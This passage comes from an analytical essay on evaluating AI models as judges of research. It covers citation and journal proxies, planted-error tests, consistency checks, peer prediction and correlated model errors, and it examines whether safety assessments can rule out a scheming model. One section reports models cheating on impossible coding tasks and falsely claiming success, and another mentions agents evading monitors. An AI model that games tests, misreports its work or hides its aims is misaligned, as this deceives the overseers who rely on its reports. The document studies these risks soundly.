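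Tong and colleagues regard citations as a community's joint verdict, drawing on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the verdicts of qualified judges. They have fairly good evidence that the models learned more than the fashions of a single field. Training improved accuracy on papers published a year later, and training on computer science alone improved accuracy in mathematics and physics. The gains also held when both papers in a comparison were linked to the same academic, which makes fame a less likely explanation. The model trained on citations also became better at predicting which of two conference submissions received higher review scores.

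None of this establishes that the more cited paper was the better one. A fashionable topic and a clear abstract may please reviewers and also attract citations. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model bases its choice on publication date, relevance and "citation momentum", which are reasons to expect attention. The models also read finished abstracts, which often report how well the idea worked. Someone choosing between proposals doesn't have that information. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are an imperfect measure and may miss papers whose influence comes late.

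### Journals as the outcome

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reject citations as a measure of judgment. They argue that citations depend on prestige, and that a reviewer who has to decide now can't know them because they build up over years. They prefer to predict which journals accept a piece of work.

Researchers reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory. Judges had to say which of four tiers of journal had published each article, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, the only field with human judges, a small fine-tuned model correctly classified 59.2% of the 120 pitches. Eleven leading models without fine-tuning averaged 31.1%. The majority verdict of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6%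 of the time, excluding the 31 pitches on which their votes tied.

The 48 experts seem to have roughly agreed on which pitches were better but disagreed on where one tier ended and the next began. Their kappa of 0.047 alone would suggest that they had almost no common view of quality, but Krippendorff's alpha, in a form that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.307.

This matters for the comparison because the fine-tuned models had been trained on 4,479 examples of where the journals draw those lines. Their advantage was much smaller in a separate test, where models only had to choose the better of two pitches. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% before fine-tuning and 74% to 79% for three other leading models. Much of the lead in the four-tier test may therefore come from knowing where the lines are. Gong and colleagues did not report expert results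 on pairs.

Journal tiers also don't replace opinion with results, because editors and reviewers decide where an article appears. The labels still reflect expert judgment, including any biases that editors share. Gong and colleagues themselves call the tier a proxy, not the true quality.

### Whether anyone takes up the idea

An examiner can check whether other researchers later pursue an idea, as Zhong and colleagues did, instead of measuring esteem. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier literature on 52 topics and compared up to five ideas at a time with the papers that followed. The older and smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1. Their forecasts were also broader, which makes a match more likely, but Li and colleagues could not determine how much this contributed to the scores.

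A precise idea, by contrast, can get too little credit. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that comparison with a later paper rewards a model for recovering the one path that researchers happened to take, and gives no credit for an equally good path that nobody took. They instead require every proposal to name the observation that would prove it wrong. This makes it clearer what a later result would mean, but somebody still has to run the test. In the meantime, they rank the proposals by having judges compare them.

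### What happens when people carry out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that opinions about untested ideas can mislead. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored research ideas from experts and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, 24 from the AI and 19 from the experts. Participants chose a topic and received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They spent 103 hours on average and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

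| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, so reviewers had overrated the AI ideas. The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance.

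Reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely beat simple alternatives, lacked proper comparisons or cost too much to run. In six projects, researchers had replaced an AI proposal's expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, and reviewers sometimes criticised this change. Excluding these six projects did not change the conclusion.

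Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Noise explains some of this. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3 and each score averages four reviews, the correlation between the two sets of scores could be at most 0.63 even if the experiments revealed nothing new. But noise would not lower one group's scores so much more than the other's.

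The study supports judging ideas by their results, but it still relied on people to interpret those results. Two reviewers can look at the same table and disagree about whether an improvement is worth the trade-offs. The AI system it tested is also several generations old, so the size of the gap may not apply to ideas from current models.

### Standards that shift

Expert opinion also changes over time, which is another reason to use results. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They included one human-written idea in both rounds without telling the participants. The two overall ratings of this idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, so the participants were only moderately consistent with themselves.

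Even this result may overstate the researchers' consistency. The repeated idea was different for each researcher and came from their own field, so someone who rates everything generously would give it a high score both times and appear consistent. If everyone had rated the same ideas, Zhang and colleagues could have separated generosity from a stable view of a particular idea.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and had it select new ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But the idea repeated in both rounds gained 0.44 points without changing, and the improvement disappeared after a correction for this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning an AI to one round of ratings brings only temporary gains.

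The study's title overstates the case for drift, because the average rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant. The correction is also imprecise, since it subtracts each person's change on a single idea, and a real gain of up to 0.45 points remains possible. The researchers also did not detectably change the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. The study is better evidence that individual ratings are unstable than that standards moved in a common direction.

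Standards do seem to change over longer periods, and proxy outcomes change with them. Gong and colleagues trained one model on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from 2025 onwards. It was right 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions, and it predicted the top tier about 50% too often. They attribute this to stronger competition to publish in the best journals. Benchmark scores are less affected by such changes, but a benchmark that mattered in 2020 may no longer measure anything researchers care about.

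### Questions on which no result arrives

Some safety research produces outcomes that forecasters can be scored on. Wen and colleagues' jailbreaking example is one. Six of the 43 projects in Si and colleagues' study also concerned safety, including ways to make models more robust by changing their instructions. The attack counts from the scaffold proposal could also be used.

But winning on a benchmark is sometimes the wrong measure of success. The rival proposal concerns defences that do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. A judge trained on benchmark results would learn to favour those defences. The better label would be how a defence performs against attackers who have had time to adapt, but those results usually arrive after people have begun to rely on the defence.

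For the most important safety questions, such as whether a more capable system would hide its aims, we might not learn the answer until the harm has happened. Citations would arrive sooner, but they would show which safety work other researchers noticed, and a field can neglect a danger for years.

Supporters of this standard can reply that examiners don't have to wait for every answer. Examiners could score judges on the questions that do resolve, as researchers have scored forecasts of which published findings will replicate, and give the successful judges more weight on other questions. That would at least expose judges who are confidently wrong about ordinary experiments. But good scores would justify trusting a judge on open safety questions only if the judge's skill carried over to them. The small model that lost its lead on unfamiliar leaderboards is a reason not to assume that skill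 carries over this way.

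## The case for tests that need no answer key

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an agent can work out which model is monitoring it, and a 40% chance that the agent can do so and will use that knowledge to get an attack past the monitor. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because the second outcome requires the first and so can't be more likely. An examiner can catch this error without running an experiment or asking an expert.

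Some researchers therefore look for failures of judgment that they can demonstrate without knowing the right answer. This is a more modest goal than showing that a model matches experts or predicts results. A model that passes may still be wrong, but failing is a reason not to rely on it. Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself, notices planted errors, gives the same verdict when asked again, or predicts the verdicts of others.

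### Contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method. The examiner picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way and checks whether the model's answers are too. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, though the examiner can't tell which.

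*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules of this kind, including these four:

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |

ACCoRD, which makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies such rules to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues had models write nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types and filtered them automatically. They then checked and approved 567 themselves, and only these count towards the index. For each constraint, models give probabilities or an order of preference. For example, separate copies of a model may estimate P(A) and P(A and B), so that neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's. The examiner checks that P(A) is at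 least as high as P(A and B). In August 2026, even the best models fell well short of perfect consistency.

A judge who breaks these rules could do better whatever the truth is. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and its negation 50%, which adds up to 120%. Lowering both by ten points reduces the total squared error in either case:

| Probabilities for the claim and its negation | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
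|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The same holds for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, since some consistent set always has a lower squared error. But consistency lowers the error by only 0.02 here, and the error depends far more on whether the judge favored the correct answer about the claim.

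A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong about everything. Suppose a judge is certain that no AI model will ever hide its aims. It gives 0% to the claim that some model will, 100% to the claim that none will, and 0% to every claim that implies some model will. These answers satisfy all four rules but could be disastrously wrong. A judge that ranks proposals by length will also never have contradictory preferences.

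Failing a consistency check also doesn't prove that a system is bad at its task. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, on pairs of positions that must be equally good, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated. The program rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of 200,000 random cases. In a position from a master-level game, the program put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

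A contradiction is not enough reason to reject a judge, since Leela, one of the best chess players in the world, contradicts itself. Cooper and colleagues conclude only that, by default, nobody should trust a model's reasoning on the set of questions where it is inconsistent. They do treat frequent inconsistency as a sign of poor reasoning in general, and the chess results give this some support. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, which makes it stronger, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of three to seven.

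### Errors planted in papers

An examiner who puts an error into a paper knows that it is there, even if nobody can say how good the paper is. Medical journals have tested their human reviewers this way. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help them find more. Smith (1997), then editor of the *BMJ*, reported in an editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five of the errors and 16% found none.

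*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

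A journal usually asks more than one reviewer. Three reviewers who each found 29% of the errors independently would together find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, they most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Reviewers who missed this flaw were less likely to recommend rejection. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

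### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers did badly on the first large tests. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had a model break one link in the reasoning of nearly 150 AI papers, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. They then compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions. The altered papers should have received lower scores, more criticism and more comments about soundness, but the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

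In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made the task easier by telling models to look for errors. The models ranked passages by how likely they were to contain one. The best model, GPT-5, had the right passage in its top three 19% of the time and in its top ten 39% of the time. *ProReviewer* (2026) went back to ordinary reviews and used 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers. Its own system, built on a small model, did best but mentioned only 27% of the errors. The system had written some of the others in its notes but left them out of the review.

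Newer models did much better in tests from 2026. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made them subtler and created many of them by deleting information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 30 papers too recent to be in the models' training data.

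| | Where the errors were | Best system found |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 flawed machine-learning papers | 39%, within ten guesses |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 AI papers, one error each | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Papers from eight fields | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 errors in psychology papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in astrophysics papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in machine-learning papers | 81% |

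The 70–80% in the last four rows isn't directly comparable with the 30% that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found. The papers and errors were different, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, while many of the AI systems were told to search a paper for problems. Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their papers to human reviewers, so their tests can't show how much better the AI systems are than human reviewers.

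Instructions can greatly affect how well a model does. Zubeldia and colleagues gave models either one sentence asking for a referee report or a 978-line prompt explaining what to check. On the machine-learning papers, the longer prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 11% to 51%. On the astrophysics papers, a Claude agent that could run code wrote none with the short prompt and detected 29%, compared with 61% with the longer one. A low score may therefore rule out a model used in a particular way, but the same model might pass with better instructions.

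Some errors can't be found by reading the paper alone. In the astrophysics papers, most systems missed at least three-quarters of the errors about what a cited paper had found. One system, which had to download every cited paper and check the claim against it, caught 47%. The Claude agent could have downloaded them too, but never did. Omissions are also hard to notice. All the systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, each of which he had made by removing something. From one paper he had cut the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Its absence should have prompted a reviewer to ask whether they had.

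### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted error, so the number of false alarms matters too. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments to find 71 errors. Some of the other 441 comments may point out real faults in the original papers, but he didn't check them. Systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their systems clean copies of the papers, and had other AI models and software check the complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers. Users of a public version of the best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test liked about 59% of the comments they voted on, and mostly complained about false alarms and trivial points.

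Combining reviewers finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83% of the errors, compared with 72% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93%.

### From flaws to importance

Finding flaws is only part of judging research. A reviewer could catch every wrong sign and misquoted source in a paper without realising that its question wasn't worth asking. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty and significance because these generally have no clear ground truth.

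Nguyen and colleagues tried to connect the two by counting how many comments each system made on strong and weak conference papers. When they paired one of each, their best system made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. But the pairs were very unequal. One set compared the most-cited papers with rejected papers that were never published elsewhere. When they compared papers that a conference had singled out for praise with a random selection of its rejections, the figure was 66%, and the margin of error included chance. Counting faults may also penalise ambitious work, which gives a reviewer more to object to.

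Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the errors researchers make. Litvak spread his planted errors evenly over many types, but the types AI systems miss could be the most common or the most serious in practice. The results are better evidence that a reviewer is unreliable than that it is reliable. A reviewer that overlooks a contradiction between a paper's abstract and its results should not decide alone which safety claims to believe.

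### Telling items apart and repeating the verdict

An examiner can also learn something from a judge's ratings without knowing whether any of them is right. A good judge should give different ratings to proposals that differ and similar ratings to the same proposal on different days. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio combines the two:

ratio = variance between ratings of different items / variance between repeated ratings of the same item

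To make the two variances comparable, the top one is the variance of each item's average rating, multiplied by the number of repeats.

Ruth, from the earlier example of four proposals, is swayed by polished writing. Leo is a new judge who considers importance and tractability, but his ratings depend heavily on his mood. Only proposal A deserves funding. Each judge rates the proposals twice, from 1 to 10.

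| Proposal | Worth funding | Polished | Ruth's ratings | Leo's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 2, 3 | 9, 6 |
| B | no | yes | 9, 8 | 6, 3 |
| C | no | yes | 8, 9 | 3, 6 |
| D | no | no | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |

Ruth's average ratings are 2.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 12. Multiplying by two, the number of times she rated each proposal, gives 24. Her two ratings of each proposal differ by one point, which gives a variance of 0.5, so her ratio is 24 / 0.5 = 48. For Leo, the same calculation gives 8.5 / 4.5, or about 1.9. Someone rating four proposals at random could easily score that high. Leo's averages put proposal A first, while Ruth's put it joint last.

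Ruth scores well because she applies an irrelevant standard very consistently. The ratio measures reliability and contains the same information as an intraclass correlation between a judge's first and second ratings, which is 0.96 for Ruth and 0.31 for Leo. The psychologists who devised the ratio accept that a high value doesn't prove expertise, but they think every expert must have one. However, even an excellent judge would have a low ratio on a shortlist of nearly equal proposals.

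Evidence that the ratio tracks skill is mixed. Professional ergonomists had higher ratios than ergonomics students when judging patients' risk of arm disorders. In simulated air-traffic control, ratios fell as the number of planes rose and the task got harder. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various kinds of weather. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly in their first study, and ratios did not rise with flying experience.

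The test is easy to run on AI models because, unlike people, they don't remember their earlier ratings when they start a new session. But if a model's settings remove all randomness, it will give identical text the same rating every time, so the variance between repeats will be zero and the ratio will be infinite. The examiner should therefore reword the proposals or change their order between repeats. A low ratio would then show that the model responds to things that shouldn't matter, though a high ratio wouldn't show whether it resembles an expert or Ruth.

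### Rewarding judges for anticipating one another

Peer prediction methods reward judges according to how their answers relate to other judges' answers. The simplest version rewards agreement. This encourages dishonesty, since a researcher who prefers the scaffold proposal but expects most colleagues to choose its rival will get a larger reward by choosing the rival too.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Judges give their own answer and also predict how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the judges predicted:

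score = ln(actual share of judges who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean. Judges also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 researchers choose between the two proposals. Forty choose the scaffold proposal and predict that 50% will choose it. The other sixty choose its rival and predict that 20% will choose the scaffold proposal.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
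|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold proposal | 40% | 29% | +0.33 |
| Rival | 60% | 66% | −0.10 |

The minority answer scores higher because it was more popular than the group expected. This scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Researchers who like the scaffold proposal predict more support for it than its opponents do. The opponents' predictions pull down the average, so the supporters expect the proposal's actual share to exceed it and expect to score higher by giving their real opinion.

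This argument holds only if the judges start from the same background beliefs and those who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else. There must also be many judges, and each must expect the others to be honest. The score has to affect the judge too, so it gives a language model no reason to be honest unless a developer uses it to train or select models.

Even when everyone is honest, the score may reward a shared bias. Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer a weak proposal because it is well written, and they predict that 85% will choose it. The ten who see its faults predict 60%. The weak proposal then scores +0.09 and the better one −0.50. If all 100 judges had predicted 95%, the weak proposal would have scored −0.05 and the better one +0.69. The proposals and the votes are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how well the judges predict one another's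 votes.

If all the judges are copies of one model, they will tend to give the same answer and predict that the others will too. When they all do, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone scores ln(1) = 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies a similar idea to forecasts that nobody can check. Two groups work separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Suppose both groups estimate the probability that a more capable system with hidden aims would exploit the scaffold's clues in real use, and the other group's median is 30%. The squared error is then 0.0025 for a forecast of 25% and 0.09 for a forecast of 60%.

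Forecasters score best by answering honestly if they believe that the other group is trying to find the truth and has the same evidence, because their best estimate of the answer is then also their best guess at the other group's median. But a forecaster who believes the answer is 60% because of something the others will probably miss does best to say 30% if that is the median they expect from the other group. The method therefore discourages forecasters from using knowledge that only they have, which may be what makes them better judges. If both groups consist of copies of the same model, their forecasts will match closely even when they are badly wrong.

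AI models can also decide how much weight each other's verdicts deserve. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), models compare one another's responses against a list of values, such as kindness, without any correct answers. The verdicts of models that do well then count for more. Chang and colleagues assume that models that follow the values more closely are also better at recognising them in others. An examiner who used this method for research judgment would have to assume that models that write good proposals are also good at judging them.

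This weighting can make matters worse when the majority is wrong. Suppose models A and B each divide their trust 45% to A, 45% to B and 10% to C, while C gives itself 60% and the other two 20% each. C's share of the trust is 27% in a simple average, but it falls to 20% once A's and B's opinions count for more. This would happen even if C were the only model that could tell good research from bad.

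## The case that human approval cannot certify the work

Tests based on expert labels rely on experts being right often enough for their approval to be evidence of good work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts may approve badly wrong work on some of the most important safety questions, and that adding more reviewers would not reveal the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which a developer uses its current AI agents to research how to make the next, more capable model safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that well-meaning agents and reviewers could produce an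 assessment that is convincing but wrong. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, and they set aside the case in which the research fails and everyone knows it.

The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging what tests on weaker models reveal about a powerful one and deciding how far separate results support one another. Bowkis and colleagues think people's errors on such tasks are systematic, not just random. Their example is the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Most physicists accepted it despite a lack of evidence, so polling more of them would only have produced more approval. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

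### Noise and shared bias

Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of the proposal's true quality, a bias that all reviewers share and an error of the reviewer's own. If the individual errors are independent and have variance σ², the average score of *k* reviewers has an expected squared error of

shared bias² + σ² / *k*

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

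Adding reviewers who share a bias can make decisions worse. Suppose a plainly written proposal deserves 6 out of 10 and a polished rival deserves 5.5, but all reviewers overrate polished writing by one point. Their individual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single reviewer will prefer the worse proposal 59% of the time, the average of ten reviewers will favour it 77% of the time, and the average of 100 will favour it 99% of the time. A second panel of 100 from the same community would almost always agree, so the usual reliability check would not reveal the bias.

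Bowkis and colleagues expect that better training for judges and structured methods such as Delphi would help, but probably not enough. Discussion can correct a shared bias only if someone in the group notices it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts are more reliable at some tasks than others. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to establish when to trust them. Over their careers, Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders and Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

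Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that the medical literature had not yet described. Experts on world politics did not meet the conditions, and their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early 20th-century doctor often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He infected the patients because he did not wash his hands, and their illness then seemed to confirm his hunches.

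Some safety research meets the conditions fairly well. Researchers who test attacks on current models soon see which ones work and can learn what to look for. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks much of the empirical work in this field resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

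Choosing a research direction meets the conditions less well. Results can take years, and the feedback may be misleading. A direction that senior researchers favour attracts money and staff, so it produces more papers, which seem to confirm that the researchers chose well.

Human judgment is hardest to trust when the question is whether a highly capable model has hidden aims, because researchers have no record of verdicts on such models that later proved right or wrong. Griffin (2026) explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why they can't easily create one. Feedback is often either safe or direct, but not both. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what the drug does to a patient. A company that wants more productive AI can move gradually towards direct tests, because failures mostly cost it money or cause legal trouble. Alignment researchers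 can't do the same, because a failed direct test could be catastrophic.

Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually expert in only some of their activities. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A safety researcher could likewise be excellent at predicting experimental results and poor at judging what they imply, yet feel equally sure about both. Confidence helped TASTE find judgments that other researchers shared, but Kahneman and Klein warn that it is a poor guide to accuracy.

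Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking other people in the field, but they still require evidence that the consensus reflects real success, such as how much of a building a fire crew saved. Nobody can supply that evidence yet for open safety questions.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find.

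Developers train models on human feedback, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 coding errors and 100 interpretation errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the coding errors but only 20% of the interpretation errors. If training removes errors in the same proportions, 10 coding errors and 80 interpretation errors remain. Reviewers catching errors at the same rates would now find 25, down from 110, and might conclude that the agent had improved by more than three-quarters. But the errors they miss would have fallen only from 90 to 65.

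The research in this example still gets better. Training would do more harm if it also taught agents to make bad work look good, and there are signs that it does. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

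Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would check for it.

Agents can also write more than people can read carefully, so reviewers may hurry, and a safety assessment may rest on many results whose connections nobody has traced. Agents may eventually design the measures of success too, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the work that relies on it.

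Some solutions for superhuman systems might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all, which would make human approval almost worthless. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it hardly applies to the research that agents do today.

Finally, agents tend to make the same errors because they share weights and training. This matters most when someone combines their results.

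### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the view that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If this view is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but an invented example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. A developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the model passed. A harmless model always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the assumption behind the test is true, and always if the assumption is false. Each assumption has a 90% chance of being true. A scheming model therefore has a 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 probability of passing any one test, and a single pass lowers the probability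 of scheming to 0.55 / 1.55, or about 35%.

If each paper relies on a different assumption, and the assumptions are true or false independently, a scheming model passes all ten tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or 0.0025. If they all rely on the same assumption, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or 0.101.

| Papers reporting a pass | Probability of scheming, separate assumptions | Probability of scheming, one shared assumption |
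|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 9.1% |

Each paper taken alone is equally strong evidence in both columns. But a developer who overlooked the shared assumption would estimate the risk at about 1 in 400 when it was about 1 in 11. More papers of the same sort would barely reduce the actual risk. Confirming the assumption would help far more, because the ten passes would then lower the risk to about 1 in 1,000.

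In practice, the connections between papers may be hard to see, and they can change. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper whose conclusions ruled this out could become invalid at once. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but a person or an agent would have to choose them well. Kahneman and Klein found that people tend to make the same mistake as the developer in the example, because repeated flimsy evidence makes them too confident.

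The example also shows why Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight are enough. These methods help people supervise work they can't judge directly, and many of them split a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. But reviewers could check each of the ten papers perfectly and still combine them wrongly. The main alternative is to train agents on easier stand-in tasks, which works only if the skill carries over to the hard ones.

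### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Models can agree with each other much more than they agree with a human annotator. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two human annotators and five models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered, partly addressed, raised again or ignored 90 research questions. The human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with a kappa of 0.60, but each reached only 0.21 with the professional annotator. Checking one model against the other would have made the labels look far more reliable than checking either against the professional annotator.

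One of the human annotators was not an expert, so two astronomers might have agreed more. The models may also have agreed because they were right, not because they shared errors. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell which.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

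For a panel of judges, correlated errors reduce the number of votes that count. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then *k* judges provide as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

This can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to models judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops.

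| Panel | Correlation between errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

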